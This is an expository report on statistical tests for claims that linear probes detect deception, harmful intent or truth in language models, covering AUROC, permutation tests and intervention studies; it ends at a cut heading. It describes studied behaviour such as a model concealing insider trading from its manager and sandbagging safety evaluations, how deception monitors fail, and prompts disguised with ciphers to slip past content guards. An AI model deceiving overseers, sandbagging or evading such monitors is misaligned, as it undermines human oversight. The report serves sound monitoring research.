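# Statistical tests for claims that a probe detects deception, harmful intent or truthfulness in language models

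## Deception probes and the claims made from them

A probe is a small classifier that takes in a language model's internal activity and predicts some property of the text or of the model's behaviour. Before the current worry about deceptive AI, researchers used probes to test whether the layers of a neural network held information about syntax, word meaning or sentence length. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, place the peak of that work between 2016 and 2019. They add that researchers must still take care when drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

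Safety researchers have since trained probes to detect higher-stakes properties, such as whether a model is deceiving someone, whether a user who asks for help intends harm, and whether a statement is true. A model that deceives well will produce text that looks honest, but a classifier of its activations might catch deception that a reader of the text cannot. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) reported probes that distinguish deceptive from non-deceptive arguments with more than 90% accuracy. They also found up to nearly 100 linear directions that they say "encode deception". Inferring what a model encodes from a probe's accuracy takes several steps, and any of them can fail even if the others hold.

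### How researchers fit and score a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each activation contains 8,192 numbers. A response of 100 tokens therefore yields 8,000 activations, and the researcher has to choose which layer to use and whether to score tokens one by one or average them.

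A linear probe scores an activation *h* by taking a weighted sum of its components and adding a constant, *s* = *w*·*h* + *b*, where *w* is the vector of weights and *b* is the constant. Researchers usually fit *w* and *b* with logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), and finds the values that make the training labels as probable as possible while penalizing large weights. Since the score depends only on how far the activation extends along *w*, researchers often speak of a "truth direction" or a "deception direction".

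Accuracy on the training examples is worthless for judging a probe trained on activations. Suppose 200 examples from a model whose activations have 4,096 components form the rows of a matrix *X*. Each example is labelled +1 or −1 by a coin toss, and the labels form a vector *y*. A linear probe fits these labels perfectly if some *w* solves *Xw* = *y*, a system of 200 equations in 4,096 unknowns. If the rows are linearly independent (no activation is a weighted sum of the others), a solution exists for every possible *y*, so the probe can separate the examples under any labelling, meaningful or not. Activations of distinct texts generally meet this condition, but exact duplicates with opposite labels would make a perfect fit impossible. Even with about 8,200 examples, twice the number of dimensions, a random labelling of points in general position has an even chance of being separable. A heavy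 penalty on the weights can keep training accuracy below 100%, but it would still overstate how well the probe performs on new examples.

The remedy is to score the probe on held-out data, meaning examples not used to fit it. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, a probe with perfect training accuracy gets only about half of the held-out examples right, because it has learned no pattern that applies to new examples. When data are scarce, researchers use cross-validation. They split the examples into, say, five parts, train the probe on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once.

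The most common metric is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives three deceptive responses the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest responses the scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The deceptive response at 0.9 scores above all three honest ones, and those at 0.6 and 0.4 each score above two. The deceptive response therefore scores higher in 7 of the 9 possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.78. A tie counts as half a pair. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and a value well below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score negative examples above positive ones.

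Anyone who deploys a probe as a monitor has to choose a score threshold above which it flags a response, and AUROC does not provide one. A common choice is the threshold at which the detector false-positive rate (FPR), the share of honest or benign examples that the probe flags, equals 1%. The researcher then reports the true-positive rate, the share of deceptive examples that the probe flags at that threshold. This rate can be very low even when AUROC is high. Suppose five of 100 honest responses score higher than every deceptive response, and the other 95 score lower than every deceptive response. The AUROC is 0.95, but a threshold that flags at most one honest response flags none of the deceptive ones.

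### The Apollo study

Much of the later work on deception probes builds on a study from Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using two datasets that were much simpler than the situations the researchers cared about.

One dataset consists of instruction pairs. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), who rebuilt this probe for another model, describe the method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The researcher inserts the same plain factual statement as the model's response after two different system prompts (standing instructions at the head of a conversation), one calling for honesty and the other for dishonesty. The probe learns to tell from the activations of the response tokens which prompt came before, so the label records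 the instruction, not whether the response is a lie. The researcher leaves out the last five tokens of each response, so the activations come from a fragment such as "The blue whale is the", before it is clear whether the statement is true.

The other dataset consists of simple role-play scenarios. Each scenario gives a character a reason to be truthful or to mislead someone else, and the label records whether the model was truthful or misleading (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*).

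Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then applied the probes to more complex settings. In one, the model acts as a trading bot and receives an insider tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip anyway, it has to answer its manager's question about what it knew. In another, the model deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations, which is known as sandbagging. Across the test datasets, the AUROC for deceptive against honest responses was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set at a 1% detector FPR, the probe detected 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

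These numbers are impressive, but the 1% refers to ordinary chat data unrelated to deception. It measures how often the probe would raise an alarm over everyday conversation, not how often it would flag an honest trader who happens to be discussing insider information, which is the harder case. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception". Natarajan and colleagues note that the instruction-pair probe sometimes fired on completely honest responses. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give a possible reason in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a critique that shares an author with the Apollo study. Current models that deceive in elaborate ways tend to spell out their intention in written reasoning, so a probe may score well by detecting explicit language about deception. Such a probe would miss a model that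 deceived without writing about it, and could flag an honest model that discussed the subject.

### Chance, and two meanings of "false positive"

An AUROC of 0.96 on a large test set is very unlikely to be due to chance. Many probe results are much closer to 0.5 or come from much less data, and judging whether chance could explain them requires the concepts of hypothesis testing.

The null hypothesis is the possibility that a test is meant to rule out. For a probe, it is usually that the activations carry no information about the labels. If so, the held-out AUROC will scatter around 0.5, sometimes widely. For a fixed probe and independent examples, *m* deceptive and *n* honest, its standard deviation is √((*m* + *n* + 1)/(12*mn*)). Natarajan and colleagues chose their best probe using 25 deceptive and 25 honest examples set aside from each of three datasets. For each dataset's sample, the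 standard deviation under the null is 0.08.

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a score at least as high as the one observed. An AUROC of 0.60 on 25 deceptive and 25 honest examples has a p-value of about 0.11, which is to say that one useless probe in nine would do as well. (It does not mean that the probe has an 11% chance of being useless. That would depend on how plausible the effect was to begin with.)

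A researcher who reports an effect whenever the p-value is at or below 0.05 accepts a type I error rate of 5%. When there is no effect, one test in twenty will still be significant in the long run. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when it exists. In the same test set of 50 examples, an AUROC has to reach roughly 0.64 to be significant. A probe whose true AUROC is 0.75 will reach that threshold about 95% of the time, but one whose true AUROC is 0.60 will reach it only about a third of the time. Failing to find a weak effect in a test set this small is therefore little evidence that the effect is absent.

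"False positive" can refer to two unrelated errors: an honest response that the probe flags, or a statistical test's wrong conclusion about the probe as a whole. A probe with random weights can have a detector false positive rate (FPR) of exactly 1% if its threshold is set high enough to flag only one benign example in a hundred, but it will then catch only about one deceptive example in a hundred. A probe that flags 30% of honest responses may be useless as a monitor and still beat chance with a p-value below 0.001. In this report, "detector FPR" refers to flagged examples and "type I error" to mistaken tests.

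### Five claims of rising strength

When someone reports that a probe "detects deception", the sentence can mean at least five things. They need different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The labels are predictable above chance | A held-out score that beats what probes achieve on shuffled labels |
| The labels are predictable beyond surface features of the text | A score that beats classifiers given only length, punctuation or vocabulary, or a dataset whose classes match on these |
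| The score reflects deception and not a correlate | Data in which deception and its likely companions come apart |
| The probe works on new data | Scores on datasets from other sources, without refitting |
| The model uses what the probe measures | An intervention on the activations that changes what the model does |

The Apollo probes distinguish deceptive from honest responses well above chance, which is the minimum requirement. But a probe can beat chance without detecting deception. If the deceptive responses in a dataset are longer than the honest ones, for example, a probe can succeed by measuring length. The instruction pairs guard against this during training because both classes contain identical words. The test sets don't have this protection, because a model that conceals a trade writes different sentences from one that admits it. Beating chance also doesn't show how much of the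 score comes from the probe's own capacity to learn, which control tasks measure using arbitrary but learnable labels.

Even if surface features were ruled out, a probe might still respond to something that merely accompanies deception in its training data. To look for such correlates, Von Klinski and colleagues re-created the Apollo probes on Llama 3.3 70B. They asked the model factual questions, once as the default assistant and once in a persona such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and counted an answer as false if it contradicted the default assistant's. The instruction-pair probe separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.862, but in that comparison the system prompt alone is enough to predict the label. When they placed both answers after the same persona prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438, slightly worse than chance.

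A further test compared correct answers that broke an instruction with wrong answers that followed it. The model had to put its answer to a sum in square brackets, but the correct answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. The instruction-pair probe scored 0.170, so it rated the obedient wrong answer as more honest in about five pairs out of six. The probe from the role-play scenarios held up better under the shared persona prompt, where its score fell from 0.941 to 0.819, but it also scored below chance on the bracket test, at 0.393.

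One objection to the persona result is that a model playing a flat-earther on request is arguably deceiving nobody, so a detector of deceptive intent perhaps should not flag it. This objection applies less to the bracket result, which involves no persona. Truth probes have a similar problem. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it.

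The Apollo study's strongest results are on new data, where a probe trained on one-line facts scored concealed insider trading above other responses almost every time. Results elsewhere have been more mixed. Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from Google, using ten deception datasets. Probes trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the remaining 20% reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The instruction-pair probe, which was not trained on any of them, averaged 0.689 and scored 0.374 on one set of questions about known facts. Because the model is different, these results do not overturn the Apollo figures, but they do show that a near-perfect score on held-out examples from one dataset is weak evidence of performance on others.

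The table orders the claims by how much they assert, but establishing one claim does not always establish those that assert less. In particular, a probe that transfers to new data may still be detecting a correlate of deception. If the training data and the new data both contain talk of concealment wherever they contain deception, a probe for talk of concealment will transfer very well.

### Decodable is not the same as used

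The claim that a model uses the property a probe measures needs a different kind of evidence from the other claims. A property is decodable if a classifier can recover it from the activations, and it is used if the model's behaviour depends on it. Even a perfect held-out score can't establish use, because scoring a probe doesn't change the model's activations. Testing for use requires changing the activations and checking whether the model's answers change.

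Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models called 41–89% of the falsehoods that people believed in 1500 true, against 3–6% without it. The truth probes' outputs also moved towards "true" on the same statements. This correlation alone does not show that the persona changes the answer by changing what the model represents as true.

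Ghosh then removed the truth directions from the activations. If the answer depended on them, most of the persona's effect should have disappeared, but it shrank by only 0–13%. A second truth probe, fitted at the position where the model generates its answer, accounted for only 1–18% of the effect, even though its readings correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94. A probe's readings can therefore correlate closely with the answer even when the model produces that answer through some other mechanism.

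Ghosh is confident about the effect but less so about the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. Removal experiments are also hard to interpret in general, because a model may carry the same information along many directions, as the long list that Boxo and colleagues compiled would suggest. Removing a few may then leave enough information for the model to behave as before. A small effect therefore shows only that the model does not need those particular directions, and the model may still use the property through others.

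In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B. They split the model's activations into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few components. They then ranked the features by how strongly the probe weights them, and again by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer is to them. Only two features appeared in the top 16 of both lists. Removing shared features flipped the model's answer on 13–27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing equally large sets of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe did depend on something the model uses, but most of the features it weighted heavily had little effect on the answer.

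Steering experiments, which add a direction to the activations instead of removing it, have had mixed results. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe recovered the truth perfectly, but adding its direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at each of four strengths. The model gave no truthful answers in those trials before the intervention either, so the experiment could only have detected an increase. By contrast, in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), steering along truth directions from a single domain mostly improved the model's ability to distinguish correct from incorrect answers, while steering along a general truth direction worsened it.

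Smith and colleagues point out that a by-product of deception could still be used to detect it, provided that the by-product appears reliably. A monitor can therefore work even if the model doesn't use what the probe measures. But an intervention is needed to support the claim that a model uses its own representation of the truth when it decides to lie.

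## Permutation tests: comparing a probe with probes given shuffled labels

In the earlier example with three deceptive and three honest responses, the probe ranked 7 of the 9 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.78. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six responses are labelled "deceptive", and all 20 would be equally likely if the labels had nothing to do with the probe's scores. Four of them give an AUROC of 7/9 or higher, so the probability of doing this well by luck, the p-value, is 4/20, or 0.20. Even a perfect AUROC would have a p-value of 0.05, because one of the 20 labellings produces it.

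This is a permutation test. With 50 responses in each class there are about 10^29 possible labellings, so researchers draw a random sample of them instead of listing them all:

1. Score the probe with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples and leave the activations where they are.
3. Repeat, with the shuffled labels, every step of the analysis that used the real ones, and record the new score.
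4. Do this *B* times, often 200 or 1,000.
5. Compute *p* = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (*B* + 1).

The scores from the shuffles form the permutation null. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, ran such a test on 45 pairs of sentences like "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". For each pair, Vicidomini took the difference between the activations of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and found the main direction along which these differences lie. Position along that direction separated true from false sentences with a held-out AUROC of 0.938 at the best layer. Each of 200 shuffles swapped "true" and "false" at random within pairs and reran the analysis, including the choice of layer. The shuffled scores averaged 0.588, and 95% of them were below about 0.664. None reached 0.938, so *p* = 1/201. (The average is above 0.5 because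 each shuffle also reported the best of 29 layers.)

### The added 1, and the floor it sets

The added 1 in the p-value counts the real labelling along with the *B* shuffles, because the null hypothesis makes all these labellings equally likely. If the null is true, the real score is equally likely to take any rank among the *B* + 1 scores, so it lands in the top *k* with probability *k*/(*B* + 1). The plain proportion of shuffles that match or beat the real score leaves out the real labelling.

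Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation p-values should never be zero*, calculated the type I error rate without the added 1. With *m* shuffles and a threshold α, the plain proportion gives a rate of (⌊*m*α⌋ + 1)/(*m* + 1), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. At a threshold of 0.05, this is 9.5% for 20 shuffles and 5.5% for 200, which is not very worrying. At a threshold of 0.001, however, 200 shuffles give an error rate of 0.5%, five times the intended rate. In their example from genetics, if a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect, and those p-values will still be zero after any correction for multiple tests. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, used the formula with the added 1 to test which features of an input affect a model's prediction.

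*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains that the corrected formula is exact when all the shuffles are distinct and none reproduces the original labelling. Ordinary random shuffling can repeat labellings, which makes the formula's p-value slightly too large. For two groups of five and 100 shuffles, none of which matches the real score, Phipson and Smyth calculate an exact p-value of 0.0080, while the formula gives 0.0099. With dozens of examples per class, the difference is negligible.

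The added 1 also means that no p-value can fall below 1/(*B* + 1). For 200 shuffles the minimum is 1/201, or about 0.005. A p-value at the minimum means only that no shuffle did as well, so it can't be used to judge which of several effects is larger. Vicidomini's method scored 0.938 on common facts, 0.792 on a set of more obscure ones and 0.638 on a mixture of two datasets, and all three results have a p-value of 0.005. Likewise, all five representations in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) have p-values of 0.00498, although their scores differ.

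The floor on the p-value becomes a problem when a study runs many tests. A researcher who tests 20 probes and divides the 0.05 threshold by 20 needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less, which takes at least 399 shuffles. More shuffles also make the estimated p-value more precise. If the p-value from unlimited shuffling would be 0.05, an estimate from 200 shuffles has a standard error of about 0.015, and one from 10,000 shuffles about 0.002. Using too few shuffles reduces the test's power but, as Phipson and Smyth point out, does not make the test invalid.

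### Exchangeability

Treating all labellings as equally likely is valid only if the labels are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them among examples wouldn't change the data's distribution if the null hypothesis were true. Random assignment guarantees this. If a coin toss decides which treatment each text gets, and the treatment has no effect, each text was equally likely to get the other label. In the Apollo instruction pairs, each statement appears once under each system prompt, so a shuffle should swap labels within a pair, as Vicidomini's shuffles do. More generally, when several examples come from the same question or scenario, the shuffles have to account for those groups.

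*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) turns exchangeability into a check that researchers can run before they train a probe. Braun asks whether activations reveal contamination, meaning that a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. The comparison needs a second set of questions that the model has not seen, and someone who reads only the text of a question must be unable to guess better than chance which set it came from. On WikiMIA, a dataset that separates seen from unseen text by date, a classifier without access to the model reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of about 0.86, so the procedure does not produce a verdict for that dataset. On training and validation texts from the Pile, a large public training corpus, the same kind of classifier scored between 0.490 and 0.521, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

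Most deception datasets would fail this check, because their deceptive and honest responses differ in wording. A permutation test on such data is still valid for the hypothesis that the labels and the activations are unrelated. It will reject that hypothesis, and rightly so, but any difference between the classes could be the reason. (Shuffling only among texts of similar length removes one such difference.)

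Researchers sometimes conclude more from a permutation test than it supports. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes predicted whether a model answers medical questions correctly, with AUROCs between 0.710 and 0.770. When the researchers shuffled the training labels and retrained the probes, the AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers. They concluded that the probe reads "the correctness signal, not spurious structure in the hidden states". The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else, so a probe that had only learned the length of the question would also have dropped to chance. Averaging over layers also makes the gap look a little larger, since the best layers reached up to 0.622 with shuffled labels. That is still well below 0.710, so the labels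 clearly mattered.

### The spread of AUROC for a fixed probe

If the probe is fixed before anyone looks at the test data, no shuffling is necessary, because the permutation null has a known form. Rank all the test examples by score, with *n*₁ deceptive and *n*₂ honest ones. Under the null hypothesis the ranks of the deceptive examples are a random draw from all the ranks. Let *U* be the number of deceptive–honest pairs in which the deceptive example scores higher. As *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (2017) recounts, *U* then has mean *n*₁*n*₂/2 and variance *n*₁*n*₂(*n*₁ + *n*₂ + 1)/12. Dividing *U* by the number of pairs, *n*₁*n*₂, gives the AUROC, and with it the standard deviation from the previous section:

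√((*n*₁ + *n*₂ + 1) / (12*n*₁*n*₂)).

With 50 examples per class, the standard deviation is √(101/30,000), or 0.058, so a fixed probe needs an AUROC of about 0.60 to be significant at the 0.05 level in a one-sided test. The standard deviation falls to 0.041 with 100 examples per class and 0.018 with 500. When one class is much rarer than the other, the standard deviation depends mainly on the size of the rarer class. With 10 deceptive examples and 1,000 honest ones it is 0.092, and a million more honest examples would barely reduce it.

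The formula assumes independent examples and no tied scores. It also assumes that the scores of both classes have the same distribution, which is a slightly stronger null hypothesis than an AUROC of 0.5. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (2025) treats these as separate hypotheses, under which the AUROC has different variances. Suppose that all honest responses get middling scores, while each deceptive response is equally likely to score above all of them or below all of them. The true AUROC is 0.5, but with 50 responses per class the standard deviation is 0.071 instead of the 0.058 given by the formula, so the test will be significant about 10% of the time. This error is fairly harmless for probes, because the scores in this example do carry information about deception, even though a single threshold can't use it.

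### When to refit the probe

Two recent papers give different advice about step 3, and both are right because they test different hypotheses. Braun writes that computing the null requires refitting the probe for every shuffle. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced*, hold the probe fixed and warn that retraining it on shuffled labels would be wrong.

Braun's score comes from cross-validation, which uses each label to train some of the probes and to score another. Each shuffle therefore has to change the labels used for both training and scoring, which means refitting the probes. The reason is clearest when a probe is scored on its own training examples. As the previous section showed, a linear probe can fit 200 coin-toss labels perfectly, which gives it an AUROC of 1 on those examples. If the researcher keeps the probe's scores fixed and shuffles only the labels, the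 AUROC falls to around 0.5 each time. The p-value is then as small as the number of shuffles allows, even though the original labels were random. If the researcher refits the probe in each shuffle, every shuffle also gives an AUROC of 1, and the p-value is correctly 1.

Cross-validation makes the error smaller but doesn't remove it. The simplest linear probe uses the difference between the two classes' average activations as its direction. When two similar examples in different folds happen to share a label, training on either one helps the probe classify the other, so one coincidence counts twice. Let the labels be *y* = ±1, and let *K*ᵢⱼ be the similarity (dot product) of activations *i* and *j*. The sum of the held-out scores, each multiplied by its own label, is proportional to 2Σ*K*ᵢⱼ*y*ᵢ*y*ⱼ, where the sum counts each pair of examples in different folds once. For coin-toss labels this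 has variance 4Σ*K*ᵢⱼ². Freezing the held-out scores and shuffling only the labels against them removes the double counting, so the variance averages 2Σ*K*ᵢⱼ². The frozen null distribution is therefore too narrow by a factor of √2, and a test with a nominal type I error rate of 5% would reject about 12% of the time. The factor for AUROC, which summarizes the same scores differently, will not be exactly √2 but should be similar.

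*The Granularity Axis* (2026) reports two permutation tests on real activations. The researchers used 75 roles at five levels to build a direction in a language model that runs from individual to large-scale social roles. The paper reports strong evidence for the order of the levels when the shuffles keep the original direction, and weaker evidence when each shuffle rebuilds the direction from its own labels. The weaker result is the fairer one because the researchers had used the labels to build the original direction.

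Refitting the probe after each shuffle has to repeat every choice that depended on the labels. One of the tests in *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) selects the penalty on large weights again in each of 1,000 shuffles. It didn't need to repeat the standardization of the activations, because standardization doesn't use labels.

Permutation tests run quickly for probes fitted by ridge regression, so computing time, the usual reason for skipping the tests, is a poor reason here. Ridge regression fits the labels by least squares with a penalty on large weights. Its held-out predictions are a matrix times the vector of labels, and the matrix depends only on the activations, so Braun computes it once and multiplies it by each shuffled vector. With 1,000 items per class, computing the matrix took 6.5 seconds and 2,000 shuffles took another 2.4 seconds. Refitting the probe for each shuffle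 would have taken a projected 1.9 hours.

Zhang and colleagues studied whether content guards, which are classifiers that screen prompts for harmful requests, still represent a request as harmful when the user disguises it, for example with a cipher or invisible characters. They trained a probe on plain prompts and applied it unchanged to disguised ones. The null hypothesis is that this trained probe's scores are unrelated to harmfulness among the disguised prompts. The researchers use the disguised prompts' labels only to score the probe, so a permutation test should shuffle those labels.

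If they had shuffled the training labels instead, each shuffle would have produced a new, meaningless probe. Zhang and colleagues warn that the AUROCs of such probes cluster tightly around 0.5, though how tightly will vary. With 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, the AUROC of a useless fixed probe has a standard deviation of 0.041, so about one in six such probes would reach 0.54 by chance. If the retrained probes had a standard deviation of, say, 0.01, then 0.54 would look like very strong evidence. Zhang and colleagues attribute the clustering to nearly constant scores, but AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so nearly constant scores would not by themselves bring it close to 0.5.

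| What the researcher does in each shuffle | Null hypothesis | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffles all labels, refits and rescores | The activations are unrelated to the labels | A cross-validated score |
| Keeps the probe, shuffles the evaluation labels | This probe's scores are unrelated to the labels in the new data | A frozen probe on independent data |
| Shuffles the training labels, refits, scores against the true test labels | The training activations are unrelated to the training labels | Checking that training on the real labels mattered |

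The medical study and *Same Evidence, Different Target* both use the procedure in the last row. The test is valid, but a probe's good performance on its own training distribution is usually enough to reject that null hypothesis already, so rejecting it again adds little information about the new data.

A frozen probe must also be independent of the evaluation examples, which freezing alone does not guarantee. Zhang and colleagues trained their probe on 200 prompts and tested it on disguised versions of the same prompts, so it could score well by recognizing training prompts. For prompts disguised with invisible characters, the probe indicated that the two guards had represented the harmful content but let it through in 17 and 23 cases per 100. These rates fell to 8 and 7 per 100 when they trained the probe on half of the prompts and tested it on disguised versions of the other half.

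A binomial test, which treats cross-validated results as coin tosses, is an unreliable substitute for shuffling. *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* tried it on 1,000 simulated brain-imaging datasets with no effect. When each of 15 test blocks counted as one toss, the test rejected the null hypothesis in none of the datasets, though it should have done so in about 50. When each block was tested ten times with different partners and every repetition counted as a toss, the test greatly overstated significance.

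The scores of probes refitted to shuffled labels can vary widely. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) applies the test to recordings of the brain's electrical activity, with 100 shuffles per task. A probe for distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia had an AUROC of 0.670. The shuffled AUROCs had a mean of 0.517 and a standard deviation of 0.106, and the p-value was 0.099.

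### Error rates in Braun's simulations, and one that the simulations missed

Braun measured how much refitting matters by simulating activations without contamination and counting how often each of two tests wrongly reported it. The first was an item bootstrap, which resamples the test items with replacement but keeps the fitted probe, so it accounts for chance variation in the test items but not in how the probe was fitted. At a nominal 5% level, it rejected the true null hypothesis in 3.0 to 8.7% of simulations, depending on the setting. The second, the permutation test with refitting, rejected it in 2.0 to 2.5%.

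The error rates differ from 5% in the directions the theory predicts, but they are rough estimates. Braun describes 40 to 60 simulated datasets per setting. With 50, a test whose true error rate is 5% could easily show a rate from 0 to 10%, so neither the bootstrap's 8.7% nor the permutation test's 2% establishes that the test's true error rate differs from 5%.

Other choices in the analysis caused far more serious problems. Braun's statistic measures how probe accuracy changes from layer to layer. It assumes that surface differences between texts are visible in the first layers and that memory of the text appears later. This assumption fails if surface differences become easier to decode in deeper layers. In one simulation where this happened, the test rejected a true null hypothesis 72% of the time. Braun corrected for this by splitting the reference questions into two halves that differ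 on the surface, measuring the layer profile of that difference, and subtracting it. This reduced the false positive rate to 5% in that setting and to between 3% and 8% in the others.

Braun then tried the corrected test on versions of a real model that other researchers had deliberately trained on half of a benchmark's test questions, either 7 or 50 times over. The half was chosen at random, so exchangeability held by design. One of four tests was significant (*p* = 0.0075). Oddly, it was for the version trained on the questions 7 times rather than 50.

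The permutation test correctly refitted the probe for each shuffle but kept the correction fixed. That correction was an estimate from one random split of the reference questions. Braun repeated the split eight times and found that the correction varied more than the permutation null, with a standard deviation 1.30 to 1.56 times as large. For the significant result the ratio was 1.31, so the combined spread was √(1 + 1.31²), or about 1.65, times the spread used in the test. Including the correction's variance raised *p* from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

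The simulations had missed the problem because Braun's simulated texts, unlike real ones, differed on exactly the feature used to split them. This illustrates the limits of simulated error rates and how easily a test can treat an estimated quantity as known. A deception probe that subtracts the score of a length-only classifier would raise the same issue.

### Linear and nonlinear probes under a known null

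Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, audited a more demanding kind of claim, that an internal signal carries information beyond what the model's output shows. They studied routing signals in vision transformers, which classify images. These signals include how the model weights its earlier layers and which of its sub-networks it sends an input to. Researchers train one probe to predict the model's errors from its outputs and another to predict them from outputs plus routing signals. If the second probe does better, they take that as evidence that routing adds information.

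To test this inference, Liang and colleagues kept the real outputs and routing signals but replaced the correctness labels with random ones, drawn with probabilities that depended only on the model's confidence. This meant routing could not add anything to confidence, so every reported gain was a false detection. They counted a gain when the bootstrap intervals for two measures of error were both above zero.

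| Comparison | Nonlinear probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| With routing against without, given only confidence | 308 of 600 | 0 of 600 |
| Real routing against shuffled routing | 308 of 1,920 | 17 of 1,920 |
| Real routing against routing shuffled among similar outputs | 293 of 1,920 | 12 of 1,920 |
| Conditional permutation test, 79 shuffles | 30 of 1,920 | 29 of 1,920 |

The nonlinear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, gave false detections in 51% of the evaluations in the first row. Liang and colleagues traced the problem to early stopping, an option they had switched on in a popular software library, rather than to the probe's greater flexibility. The option kept the version of the probe with the best validation accuracy, but the researchers compared probes by the quality of their probabilities. A probe can get nearly all its yes-or-no predictions right long before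 its probabilities are accurate. The probe without routing stopped improving in accuracy at epoch 18 on average, when it was still badly calibrated, so the probe with routing beat an undertrained probe. When Liang and colleagues instead used the version with the best probabilities from each of the same training runs, false detections fell from 50 of 120 to none. Replacing the routing signals with random noise produced the same pattern.

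Many papers use something like the two shuffled comparisons as a control. Each compares the real probe with a probe refitted on a single shuffle, and judges the difference with a bootstrap that keeps both fitted probes fixed. Like Braun's item bootstrap, this misses the variation between one fit and the next. A full permutation test compares the real fit with many refits. If they all use the same training procedure, even a badly chosen one, and the shuffles are faithful to the null hypothesis, the real score has no unfair advantage. The last row supports this, with false detections of about 1.5% for both kinds of probe. Liang and colleagues did not shuffle uniformly. They favoured reassignments that preserve the estimated relation between routing and outputs, since the null hypothesis allows such a relation, so the test's guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

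The linear probe passed the audit partly because the artificial labels followed a logistic function of confidence, which a linear probe can fit exactly. Liang and colleagues give an example in which a linear probe would also fail. The output *O* is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the chance of a correct answer depends on *O*². A linear probe on *O* alone can do no better than a constant guess. Adding *O*² as an input improves the probe, even though *O*² contains no information beyond what is in *O*, and the improvement would remain however much data was used.

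Repairing the training procedure did not produce a good test either. When Liang and colleagues planted a weak but real signal in the routing, the repaired comparison detected it in none of 20 attempts in each of two settings, while the conditional permutation test detected it in 11 of 20 in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other.

### A study that reports its own flaws

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) lists the errors in its own significance tests, which probe studies rarely do. It used probes on diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a partly masked text instead of adding one token at a time, to predict whether the code a model writes will pass its tests. For one model, DiffuCoder, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.842 on 95 attempts at 19 programming problems, compared with 0.838 for the model's own confidence.

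The study shuffled the labels 200 times but kept the cross-validated scores fixed instead of refitting the probe each time. Since the probe was a difference of class averages, the √2 argument above applies to it fairly directly. The bootstrap was also faulty because the code merged repeated problems. Drawing 19 problems with replacement should give some double or triple weight, but each sample was in effect an equally weighted average over about 12 different problems, which makes the intervals roughly a quarter too narrow. Miglani and colleagues also chose the best layer on the same data used to report its score, and they did not average tied ranks, so a tie could count as a win or a loss instead of half of each. They therefore make no claims about significance and compare only the point estimates.

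These flaws probably do not overturn the finding that DiffuCoder's activations predict correct code. With 19 problems and five attempts at each, the AUROC of a useless fixed probe would have a standard deviation between 0.066 and 0.081, depending on how many attempts passed. Multiplying by √2 raises that to at most 0.115, so the observed AUROC of 0.842 is still about three standard deviations above chance, before allowing for the choice of layer. The difference of 0.004 between the probe and the model's confidence is far too small, on 19 problems, to show that the probe is better, and it does not show that the two are equally good either.

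## Related examples and the true sample size

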